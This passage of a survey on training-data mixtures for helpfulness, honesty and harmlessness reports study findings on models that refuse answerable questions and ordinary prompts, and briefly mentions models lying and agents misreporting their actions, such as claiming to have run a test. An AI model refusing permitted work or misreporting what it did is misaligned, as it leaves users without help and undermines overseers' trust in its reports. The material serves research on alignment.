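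Confident errors were harder to remove than other errors. Xu and colleagues call an error a *delusion* if the model is more confident in it than in its average correct answer. At a 10% share, the Llama model declined to answer 22% of the questions that had produced delusions and 44% of those that had produced other errors. At a 50% share, it declined 73% and 91%.

At a 10% share, the Llama model declined 17% of TriviaQA questions but 53% of those in a second test set, Natural Questions. Natural Questions is harder, but that explains only part of the gap, because needless refusals rose from 8% to about 44% by the same estimate. This is the most worrying result for anyone tuning the ratio, since a developer who checked only TriviaQA would think the model was only slightly cautious.

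Since the total stayed at 10,000, each added "I don't know" also replaced a correct answer. The training data contained only quiz questions, so these percentages do not apply directly to a mixture that also includes summaries, code and refusals of harmful requests.

### What the other examples teach

Ordinary instruction data can work against abstention data. If its answers contain facts that the model never learned, training on them rewards guessing. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a model to give correct answers to questions it did not know, instead of apologizing for not knowing. Its accuracy fell to 87.7% on 1,000 easy questions that it had previously answered correctly.

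In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) try to remove facts the model doesn't know from the training data. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into separate claims and asks the untrained model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers per question. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. A stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen 3 4B, the method produced 302 refusals across 3,467 conversations, or about 9%.

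A controlled test kept the prompts, the 302 refusals and the number of other answers (1,777) fixed, and varied only whether the factual claims in those other answers were known to the model. Each trained model was then asked for 500 short biographies.

| Known share of the factual claims | Biographies declined | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
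| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Refusals made up 15% of the training examples in every case, yet the proportion of biographies that the models refused to write ranged from under 1% to 43%. The share of refusals in the training data therefore doesn't reliably predict a model's behaviour unless one also knows the rest of the mixture. This is probably because a model trained to refuse some questions, but to answer confidently others that it knows equally little about, cannot learn that ignorance is the reason for refusing.

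The number of refusals in the training data also mattered. Becker and colleagues trained one model with all 302 refusals and, for a separate experiment, another with 100, both with the same 3,165 other answers. The first model declined to write 252 biographies, and the second declined 66. Going by the reported support rates, training on more refusals cut unsupported claims from about 3,800 to 2,000, while supported claims fell only from 2,989 to 2,561. That makes the extra refusals worthwhile for biographies, which are full of obscure facts. The two models differed much less on a broader set of 500 subjects.

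Refusals also became more common where the model should have answered. One test pairs answerable questions with altered versions that mention something invented. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, Recall Rewrite raised correct refusals from 51% to 79%, but needless refusals also rose from 24% to 47%, based on its precision and recall. Accuracy improved by only 2.6 percentage points, so most of the change came from the model refusing more often whether or not the question was answerable.

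Some of the training refusals were mistakes. One prompt states that all pizzas are food and that the user has eaten no food today, then asks whether the user has eaten pizza. The rewriting model replaced the correct answer with a refusal, although that answer contained no unknown claims to remove. In 114 of the 302 refusals, at most a quarter of the factual claims were unknown. The trained model refused 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. These refusals fully explain its lower score there. It would be sensible to check the training refusals by hand before changing their share of the data.

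### Whether a wrong answer shows ignorance

Testing and relabelling treats a question as unknown if the model answers it badly. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, object that a model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it. They searched the public pretraining data of the Pythia model for documents that answer TriviaQA questions. An earlier method had labelled a question unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. The pretraining data contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions labelled this way.

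Of all 11,266 questions in the test set that Kusuma and colleagues built, 10,672 have an answer in the pretraining data, which is also 94.7%. Failing the test therefore seems to be almost no evidence of whether the model had seen the answer.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the abstention data. Someone who receives a wrong date isn't helped by the right one having appeared in the pretraining data, so a developer who wants fewer wrong answers has good reason to relabel questions that the model gets wrong. But the model may then learn to deny knowledge that a differently worded question would have brought out. In one example from Becker and colleagues, nine of the model's ten answers gave the correct year for Warsaw becoming the capital of Poland-Lithuania, but Recall Rewrite still removed the claim because three answers named the wrong city.

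In *HonestLLM*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty by using requests that no language model can fulfil on its own, such as looking up a YouTube channel's live subscriber count. A good answer admits the limitation and suggests what the user could do instead. When they first tried to teach honesty and helpfulness together, the improvements were unsatisfactory, so they split DPO into two stages. The first used pairs with one honest and one dishonest answer, leaving out high-quality answers because they thought large gaps in quality would make the distinction harder to learn. The second used pairs of good, honest answers that differed in overall quality. The order in which a model sees honesty data may therefore matter as well as the amount.

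### Preference data scored for honesty

With preference data, honesty becomes one of several scores for the same answer, and a developer has to decide how much it should count. Tsoi and Dönmez test whether one can predict, before training, if a model will improve on both helpfulness and a second goal. They use multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), an extension of DPO with the loss

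$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-(1-w)\,m\Big)\right)\right]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the DPO score from before, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the more and less helpful answers, and $w$ is the objective weight on helpfulness. The margin $m$ is the score for $y_w$ minus the score for $y_l$, both from a separate reward model for the second goal. With $w=1$, the loss is ordinary DPO.

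Suppose the second goal is honesty, $w$ is 0.5, and training has just begun, so the two DPO scores are equal. If the more helpful answer is also more honest by 2 points, the loss is 2.13 and training shifts the model strongly towards that answer. If it is less honest by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the model. Changing $w$ alters the strength of this effect but adds no honesty examples, so the results don't show what share of a mixture should be honesty data.

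Tsoi and Dönmez take two measurements before this training. The *conflict rate* is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer for one goal is the worse one for the other. The *score correlation* is how closely scores for the two goals move together. To calculate it, they have the starting model, already fine-tuned on the more helpful answers, write one answer to each of 400 prompts, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores every answer for both goals. If the conflict rate is low and the correlation is high, training should be able to improve both goals.

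They tested eight settings, always with helpfulness as the first goal. Five used HelpSteer's human labels, including one that rewarded longer answers and one that rewarded shorter ones. The other three used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. The table shows how many of the tested weights improved both goals over the starting model, first with ordinary text generation and then with repetition suppressed.

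| Second goal | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Both improved | Both improved, repetition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (human) | 2.7% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (human) | 6.7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (human) | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Longer answers (human) | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shorter answers (human) | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
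| Honesty (GPT-4) | 18.1% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction-following (GPT-4) | 16.4% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (GPT-4) | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last column counts any rise in the average scores. The column before it gives the paper's own count, which is stricter and leaves out three very small gains for complexity.

With ordinary generation, the measurements predicted the HelpSteer results fairly well. Correctness and helpfulness rose together at every weight. Rewarding shorter answers produced a clear trade-off. When brevity had most of the weight, answers averaged 41 words and were less helpful.

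The predictions failed on UltraFeedback. Honesty scores fell from 0.53 to between 0.39 and 0.42, and truthfulness scores from 0.60 to between 0.42 and 0.51. The models trained for helpfulness and honesty became worse at both, so this doesn't look like an ordinary trade-off. Giving honesty more weight tended to lower the honesty score.

### Length, repetition and the honesty score

The length and repetitiveness of the answers may explain this result. The starting model's answers averaged 234 words, while those of the models trained for honesty averaged between 786 and 897, and at least 95% of them repeated a four-word sequence. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated new answers from the same trained models, penalizing repetition and blocking repeated four-token sequences. This shortened the UltraFeedback models' answers by 59% on average and raised their scores for both goals by 0.10 to 0.15.

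Honesty then scored slightly higher than in the starting model, at about 0.55 against 0.535, and was almost the same at every weighting of honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness still fell short at every weighting, with a best score of 0.574 against 0.595. Repetition therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, but perhaps not all of it for truthfulness.

The new answers may really have been more honest, or ArmoRM may simply give repetitive answers lower scores. ArmoRM scored both versions, and its own training data includes HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Tsoi and Dönmez say that settling this would require an independent evaluator.

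Suppressing repetition also weakens the case for the two measurements on HelpSteer. The goal of longer answers had a higher conflict rate than truthfulness did and a negative correlation with helpfulness, yet both goals improved at every weight. The measurements still distinguish extreme cases, such as correctness and brevity, but are much less reliable in the middle, where the conflict rates for honesty and truthfulness fall.

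The experiments also do not establish that GPT-4's labels caused the failure. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that the labels' closer link to answer length contributed, which is plausible. But the starting models also differed, with Llama 2 7B used for HelpSteer and Alpaca 7B for UltraFeedback. MODPO ran for 1,000 steps on HelpSteer and 400 on UltraFeedback. At eight examples per step, the UltraFeedback runs used about 3,200 of roughly 345,000 training pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained each model with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

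In a further test, they retrained the instruction-following reward model using only pairs where instruction-following and helpfulness disagreed. When instruction-following had most of the weight, its score rose slightly above the starting model's, while the helpfulness score fell slightly below. This came close to a trade-off, but the average changes were small. The selected pairs also differed from the full set in number and kind, so the test can't isolate the effect of disagreement.

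In their second study, they looked for a way to serve many different preferences without training a model for each. The study covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but not honesty. They trained six models at evenly spaced weights, then tried to match models trained directly at five weights in between. They compared two methods, using the nearest of the six models and averaging the parameters of the two on either side of the target weight.

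| Average gap from direct training | Helpfulness score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

For comparison, helpfulness scores ranged from −2.2 to 8.5 across the six models, and harm scores from −2.4 to 13.2. Averaging was closer overall, but its error was large at a helpfulness weight of 0.9, where it scored 6.8 for helpfulness against 4.8 for the model trained directly. The directly trained model may be the outlier, since it scored below the model trained at 0.8 despite giving helpfulness more weight. With only one run at each weight, some of these gaps could be due to noise in the directly trained models' scores.

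### Deception and agents

These experiments all leave out deception. Yang and colleagues excluded it deliberately, arguing that models in 2023 rarely gave a wrong answer when they knew the right one unless the prompt or training led them to. They expected lying to become more important as models advanced. Abstention data can't easily address lying, because the labels record whether a model answers correctly, not whether it says what it believes. A model that knew an answer but consistently gave a false one would have its answers relabelled "I don't know".

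UltraFeedback's honesty score has a similar limitation, since it rates how well an answer expresses uncertainty. Gao and colleagues define honesty more broadly, to include resistance to flattery, but they exclude agents that use outside tools. An agent can also misreport its own actions, for instance by saying it ran a test when it did not. Neither a quiz answer key nor a score for expressing doubt would detect this, so we can't use the ratios measured here to estimate how much training data it would take to prevent it.

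## Training on all three goals at once, and merging models instead

Most experiments on data mixtures balance helpfulness against one other goal. The broadest test of all three together is *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, which Jinluan Yang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Ant Group presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They compared training one model on pooled data with *model merging*, in which developers train a *specialist model* on each kind of data and then combine the specialists' parameters without further training.

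They used ten preference datasets, sorted by what the labels judge:

| Labels judge | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer, Py-DPO, Distilabel-Orca, Distilabel-Capybara |
| Honesty | Truthy-DPO, GRATH |
| Harmlessness | UltraSafety |
| Helpfulness and honesty | UltraFeedback |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF, Nectar |

They trained one specialist model for each row, and other models on mixtures of all the data, with one pass of DPO. Every model started from Llama 3 8B Instruct or Mistral 7B Instruct.

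The helpfulness score averages eight tests, mostly of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The only test of conversation, MT-Bench, hardly affects the average because it is scored out of 10 and the others out of 100. Honesty is measured by a single test, HaluEval-Wild, in which GPT-4 checks 500 answers for invented information. Harmlessness is the average of the SALAD-Bench safety rate and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answers. This average can be misleading, because a model that becomes less safe can still score higher if it answers more of the harmless prompts.

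### Whether helpfulness data improves everything

The paper's main finding about the data is that helpfulness training benefits all three goals, while honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. The table splits harmlessness into its two parts and gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

| Training data | Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers (SALAD-Bench) | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) |
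|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Llama | +0.9 | +1.5 | −1.3 | +15.1 |
| Helpfulness | Mistral | +0.8 | −1.6 | −3.2 | +6.0 |
| Honesty | Llama | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Honesty | Mistral | −1.1 | +3.0 | +5.9 | −13.9 |
| Harmlessness | Llama | 0.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Mistral | +0.2 | −3.2 | +7.4 | −5.1 |

Helpfulness data made both models less safe. Their harmlessness averages rose only because they refused fewer harmless prompts. Mistral's honesty score also fell, from 62.17 to 60.60, so even by the paper's own measures, the claim that all three goals benefit is false for Mistral.

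Honesty data made both models safer on SALAD-Bench, by nearly as much as harmlessness data did. It weakened harmlessness only by increasing over-refusal. Harmlessness data lowered Mistral's honesty score by 3.2 points, but Llama's by only 0.2 points, or one answer in 500. A score near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could account for most of the honesty changes in the table.

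It can't easily explain why Mistral's honesty fell from 62.2 to 50.6 when the researchers trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar, while the same data raised Llama's honesty by a point. Whether two goals conflict seems to depend on the starting model and the particular dataset, and two models are too few to support a general rule about "honesty data" or "harmlessness data". The table fits a more modest reading, in which honesty and harmlessness data mostly push a model towards refusing and helpfulness data pushes it away from refusing.

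### Three ways of choosing the mixture

In the simplest mixing method, the researchers set the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data by hand. In the second, they selected data with ArmoRM, the reward model that scores answers on several qualities. In the third, they used a measure of conflict from *Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

Wu and colleagues call their measure *alignment dimension conflict*. They train a reward model on a whole preference dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each goal $s$. They then make one copy per goal, train copy $i$ further on goal $i$ alone, and record its new accuracies $\bar u_{i,s}$. With $n$ goals, the conflict score is

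$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min(\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\;0)\big)^2$$

The score counts only losses on the other goals and squares them, so one large loss raises it more than several small losses with the same total. If extra helpfulness training lowers harmlessness accuracy by 10 points, and extra harmlessness training lowers helpfulness accuracy by 4 points, the score is $(100+16)/2=58$. This score measures how training on one goal affects another, unlike Tsoi and Dönmez's conflict rate, which counts disagreements between labels.

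HH-RLHF scored 85 and UltraFeedback 67. Wu and colleagues then built a dataset, also called Hummer, that scored 14. GPT-4 named the qualities relevant to 400 UltraFeedback pairs, reduced the 37 it found to six that conflict little, and assigned each pair to the quality on which its two answers differ most. Sampling more often from whichever quality the reward model was judging least well lowered the score further, to 11.

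Hummer's six qualities are accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. They don't include harmlessness or admitting ignorance, so the low score partly reflects the omission of goals that cause conflict. Leaving out harmlessness also limits the safety gains from training. On Siththaranjan and colleagues' safety test, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF preferred the unsafe answer 46.2% of the time. Further training on the harmlessness data lowered this rate by 22.5 points, while training on empathy, the most effective of the six qualities, lowered it by about 12.

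Jinluan Yang and colleagues applied the idea to their own pool, using GPT-4 to refine the pool until its conflict score was below 20. This changes which examples the model trains on as well as their proportions, so if the resulting mixture does better than a hand-set ratio, the proportions may not be the reason.

### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. If $\theta^0$ is the starting model, $\theta^i$ is specialist $i$, and the weights $w_i$ sum to one, then

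$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta^i=\theta^0+\sum_i w_i\,(\theta^i-\theta^0)$$

The *task vector* $\theta^i-\theta^0$ is the change that training made to the model's parameters. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.0, helpfulness training moves it to 1.4, and harmlessness training moves it to 0.8. The task vectors for that parameter are +0.4 and −0.2, and averaging the two trained models equally sets it to 1.1.

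*Rewarded soup* uses the same formula for models trained on different rewards, with weights that reflect how much the developer cares about each goal. The developer can vary these weights to trace out a trade-off curve without another training run. *Task arithmetic* adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a scaling factor, so the merged model can be further from the starting model than an average would be.

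Averaging lets opposite changes cancel, as in the example, and several methods try to prevent this by discarding part of each task vector. TIES removes small changes and resolves conflicts in sign. DARE removes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. DELLA does the same, but the probability of removing a change depends on its size. Breadcrumbs removes the largest and smallest changes.

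These methods treat each parameter separately, although a layer's parameters form a matrix and work together. TSVM therefore uses *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites a matrix of changes $\Delta$ as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta=\sum_j s_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each pattern $u_jv_j^{\top}$ responds to one direction in the layer's input by adding one direction to the layer's output, and the singular value $s_j$ is the pattern's strength. TSVM keeps the strongest patterns from each specialist, adjusts them so that different specialists' patterns are at right angles to each other, and adds them to the starting model.

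The researchers' own method, RESM, builds on TSVM. It weights the specialists in each layer by how much of their change comes from values more than three standard deviations above the mean. It also keeps more patterns in layers where most changes are tiny. A February 2025 version of the paper called the method R-TSVM and gave it an honesty score of 57.20 on Llama, compared with 58.20 in the latest version. The scores for Hummer and TSVM are the same in both versions.

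### The size of merging's lead

The latest version ranks methods by their average percentage gain over the starting model across the three goals. The table gives this figure for all three mixtures and some of the merges.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, hand-set ratio | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Mixture, ArmoRM | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixture, Hummer's measure | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Merge, plain average | 7.4% | 0.0% |
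| Merge, rewarded soup | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| Merge, TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Merge, DARE | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Merge, DELLA with TIES | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| Merge, TSVM | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Merge, RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Of the twelve existing merging methods the researchers tested, only three beat the best data mixture on Llama, and only three did on Mistral. In the February version, which compares plain averages of the three scores, TSVM beats the best mixture by 64.70 to 63.05 on Llama and by 61.67 to 61.04 on Mistral.

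Some printed averages do not match the underlying scores. For the Hummer mixture on Llama, SALAD-Bench and OR-Bench scores of 92.10 and 50.11 should average 71.1, but the paper prints 73.21. The helpfulness average is also slightly too high. Recalculating from the individual tests lowers the mixture's gain from 10.2% to about 8.8%, which six of the twelve merges exceed. A similar error understates DELLA's result on Mistral, where four merges beat the best mixture after correction. The corrections favour merging, but too few methods beat the mixtures to show a general advantage.

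The individual scores show where the lead comes from.

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Hummer mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Llama | TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 |
| Llama | RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral | Hummer mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral | TSVM | 43.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| Mistral | RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

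On Llama, TSVM's lead over the mixture comes almost entirely from answering harmless prompts more often. TSVM was less safe and slightly less helpful than the mixture, and its honesty advantage was three answers in 500. If harmlessness were measured by SALAD-Bench alone, the mixture would average about 69.3 over the three goals and TSVM 68.3, while RESM would score about the same as the mixture. The result on Mistral is smaller but clearer, since both merges beat the mixture on both safety tests and lost only a little honesty.

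Llama 3 initially refused nearly three-quarters of the OR-Bench prompts, so any method that reduced over-refusal would score well. The specialist model trained only on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar gained 9.7%, about as much as the best mixture of all ten datasets. Training Llama on groups of datasets in sequence gained 13.0% after two stages, the same as TSVM, but left honesty below its starting level. Because this measure of balance can rise while honesty falls, it is a weak basis for choosing between mixing and merging.

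The mixtures also seem to have had less tuning. For each specialist, the researchers tried four values of DPO's $\beta$ and two learning rates and kept the best model, but they do not report the same search for the mixtures. The hand-set ratios kept the combined share of honesty and harmlessness data between about 5% and 17%, so the researchers did not test more honesty data with less harmlessness data, or an even split. The best of twelve merges is also more likely to score well by chance than the best of three mixtures.

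How far each method moves the model may matter too. The five Llama specialists averaged 38 on OR-Bench, and the plain average of their parameters scored 41. TSVM scored 68, higher than any specialist, probably in part because it adds the specialists' parameter changes instead of averaging them. That can't be the whole explanation, because task arithmetic also adds the changes and scored only 28. Training on a mixture for longer, or with a smaller $\beta$, might have moved the model as far as TSVM did.

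Once the specialist models exist, a developer can try another merge without any training, whereas each new data ratio requires another training run. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same amount of compute, and merging might well perform better.

### When a merge can replace joint training

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out when the two approaches should agree. Its subject is models that grade answers, but the argument is general and a version with one parameter is enough to see it. Suppose the losses for two goals are the parabolas $a(\theta-\theta^1)^2$ and $b(\theta-\theta^2)^2$, so each specialist ends at its own minimum. Training on both, with weights $w$ and $1-w$, gives

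$$\theta=\frac{w\,a\,\theta^1+(1-w)\,b\,\theta^2}{w\,a+(1-w)\,b}$$

If the curvatures $a$ and $b$ are equal, joint training ends at the weighted average of the specialists. Suppose instead that the specialists are at 1 and 0, with equal weights, $a=9$ and $b=1$. Joint training then ends at 0.9, because moving away from 1 raises the first goal's loss steeply, but averaging gives 0.5. Merging does not account for how sensitive each goal is, and more data does not remove the resulting error. However, merging can be less affected by noise in a small sample.

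Real losses resemble parabolas only over short distances, so merging should work best when specialists stay close to their shared starting point. Results from October 2026 fit this. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains GPT-2 specialists on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF and merges them. With DPO, the merged model was about 2.7 percentage points less accurate on each goal than the specialist. With supervised fine-tuning, it was 10 to 11 points less accurate, which left it barely above chance. The paper attributes the difference partly to DPO's changes overlapping less.

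In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, both made by supervised fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As they gave the programming specialist more weight, the merged model's score on a mathematics test fell from about 85 to below 50, and no weighting matched both specialists. They then trained each specialist on 70% of its own subject and 30% of the other. Merges of these specialists did well on both subjects over a wide range of weights. Jinluan Yang and colleagues made their specialists with a single pass of DPO on finished assistants, which is about the most favourable case for merging. A developer starting from a base model may have to choose a data mixture for every specialist, which merging was meant to avoid.

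Other direct comparisons, however, favour merging. In 2024, a separate paper with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, reported that merging beat mixing by up to 10% in safety and 8% in general performance across six languages. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a company built its in-house model. Reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once repeatedly made the model worse at following exact instructions, so the developers trained specialist models and merged them.

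*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) finds the opposite for a small model that chooses between options instead of writing text. The best merge not tuned on the test questions kept 64% of the specialists' gains, while joint training on the pooled data reached about 120%. Joint training can exceed 100% because each specialist learns only from its own data, while the joint model learns from all the specialists' data. None of these three comparisons covers honesty.

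Developers can also train after merging. *MAPES* (2026) merges models specialised in different values, then runs DPO on the merged model with a penalty that keeps it close to the original models' combined behaviour. The whole process takes 15 to 19% more computing time than ordinary DPO.

### Putting the trade-off in the prompt

In an earlier paper, *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested all three goals without fixing a compromise between them. They trained Mistral 7B on prompts tagged with a desired level of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, from 1 to 5. They used UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and their own UltraSafety, which has 3,000 harmful instructions, each with a jailbreak and four answers.

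Training begins with supervised examples whose tags match the scores of their answers. In the DPO stage that follows, the tag decides which answer in a pair counts as better. Each answer receives the score

$$R=\sum_i \omega_i\,g_i,\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the tag sets goal } i\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's rating on goal $i$, $c_i$ is the level requested, and $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are objective weights. Take one answer rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another rated 3 and 5. With $\omega_i=0.5$ for both goals and $\lambda_i=1$, a request for harmlessness 5 gives them 0.5 and 1.5, so the second wins. A request for harmlessness 1 gives them 2.5 and −0.5, so the first wins. The pair no longer contributes contradictory labels for one prompt, because the tag makes it two different prompts.

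GPT-4 rated the models from 1 to 10 on each goal. All the models in the table were trained on the same data. Curry-DPO is a variant of DPO.

| Training and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
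| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, best tag for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

Guo and colleagues' reported average of 7.69 comes from using a different tag for each test. With any single tag, the model did no better than Curry-DPO, and asking for harmlessness cut helpfulness to 4.09. The method is therefore good at moving between trade-offs, but there is little evidence that it found a better one. The harmlessness test also contained only jailbreak prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal.

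When the model is in use, someone would have to pick the right tag for each request, and a person who wants help with something harmful is unlikely to pick the harmlessness tag. *When the Model Said ‘No Comment’, We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) automates the choice with a router that sends each prompt to specialists in the three goals. It reports gains in helpfulness and truthfulness and 4.3% fewer safety violations, but the system's safety then depends on how well the router recognises harmful requests.

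## Predicting a good mixture from small trial runs

The simplest way to improve a mixture is to add or remove one dataset, retrain the model, and compare the two versions on the same tests. Researchers call this an *ablation*. According to *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), developers still rely mostly on this kind of trial and error. Meta, for instance, adjusted the mixture in each round of Llama 3's post-training, repeating some high-quality sources several times and using less of others.

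*Tülu 3* (2024) documents the process unusually well, because its developers published the data, the code and the full recipe along with the models. The instruction-tuning set has 939,344 examples from 17 datasets, and the developers refined the proportions by hand. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues credit that refinement with raising average benchmark scores by over 10%. The Tülu developers also kept some benchmarks out of development. When developers try dozens of mixtures and keep the one that scores best, its score is partly luck, and they can measure how much only with tests they didn't use to choose it.

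A small dataset may have too little effect to measure at its normal share. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, tests each new source by giving it half of a trial mixture and taking the other half from the previous mixture. These trials make a bad source easy to spot, but they help little in choosing the right share, since a dataset that does harm at 50% might be useful at 2%.

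Ablations can also mislead because a dataset's effect depends on what accompanies it. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report from a team at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, a model trained on mathematics alone scored only 14.83 on a coding test, partly because the grader often could not extract its badly formatted code. The team held back from adding mathematics until they found that a little code data largely fixed the formatting, and their final mixture was 60% mathematics.

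Testing every combination is rarely possible. If the weights move in steps of one-eighth, three datasets allow 45 mixtures, but Tülu 3's 17 datasets allow 735,471. Some developers use a simple rule instead. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe one called temperature sampling, common in multilingual models, which sets the weight of a dataset with $n_i$ examples to

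$$w_i=\frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

The weights are proportional to the sizes of the datasets at $T=1$ and approach equality as $T$ grows. HH-RLHF's 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at $T=1$, and 0.62 and 0.38 at $T=2$. The rule requires no trial runs, but it doesn't account for what a model learns from each dataset.

Developers seldom publish the proportions they settle on, and the ZTE team gives this as a reason for publishing theirs. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, also gives its proportions. General instruction-following supplies 80.1% of the tokens in its instruction tuning and coding only 0.3%, while 29% of the pairs in its preference data are in the "harmful" category. More often, a report describes the adjustment without the numbers. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, reports that too much long-reasoning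 data made the model worse at following instructions, and that its developers kept changing the proportions until they were satisfied.

### From trial runs to a predicted mixture

Automated methods replace some of this judgement with a fitted function. Most began in pretraining, where developers combine many sources of text and can afford only one full run. They usually follow the same steps:

1. Draw a set of different mixtures, often at random.
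2. Train a cheap model on each one and record its score.
3. Fit a function that predicts the score from the weights.
4. Find the weights with the best predicted score.
5. Train on those weights and check the prediction.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has ordinary tasks, refusals of harmful requests, and answers to harmless lookalikes. Six cheap models get these scores out of 100 on a measure that combines helpfulness, safety and over-refusal:

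| Tasks | Refusals | Lookalikes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 56 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 42 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 54 |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 42 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 50 |

Writing $r$ for the share of refusals and $b$ for the share of lookalikes, the quadratic function that passes through all six scores is

$$\hat y=50+80r+60b-250r^2-200b^2+100rb$$

The function peaks where its slope in both directions is zero, so $80-500r+100b=0$ and $60-400b+100r=0$. The solution is $r=b=0.2$, which means 60% tasks, 20% refusals and 20% lookalikes. The predicted score is 64, well above the best trial. If the target model then scores 63, the developer can stop, but if it scores 55, the developer adds that result to the table and fits the function again. Real searches need more than six runs, because a quadratic with six coefficients will fit any six scores like these exactly,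 including their noise.

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* that the predicted optimum has to transfer both from the mixtures tried to an untried one and from the small runs to the full run. Only the last of the five steps tests either kind of transfer.

The ZTE team ran a search like this for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. After giving it some basic reasoning training, they ran short trials on different proportions of mathematics, code and science, and fitted a regression to the average gain on their benchmarks. The predictions were poor at first but improved as results came in. The search settled on 0.6 mathematics, 0.2 code and 0.2 science, which did better than mixtures such as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Similarly, the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) fits smooth curves to the effect of each category of instruction data, using models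 with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### The shape of the fitted function

RegMix, one of the best-known methods, can use the simplest function of all:

$$\hat y=b_0+\sum_i b_i w_i$$

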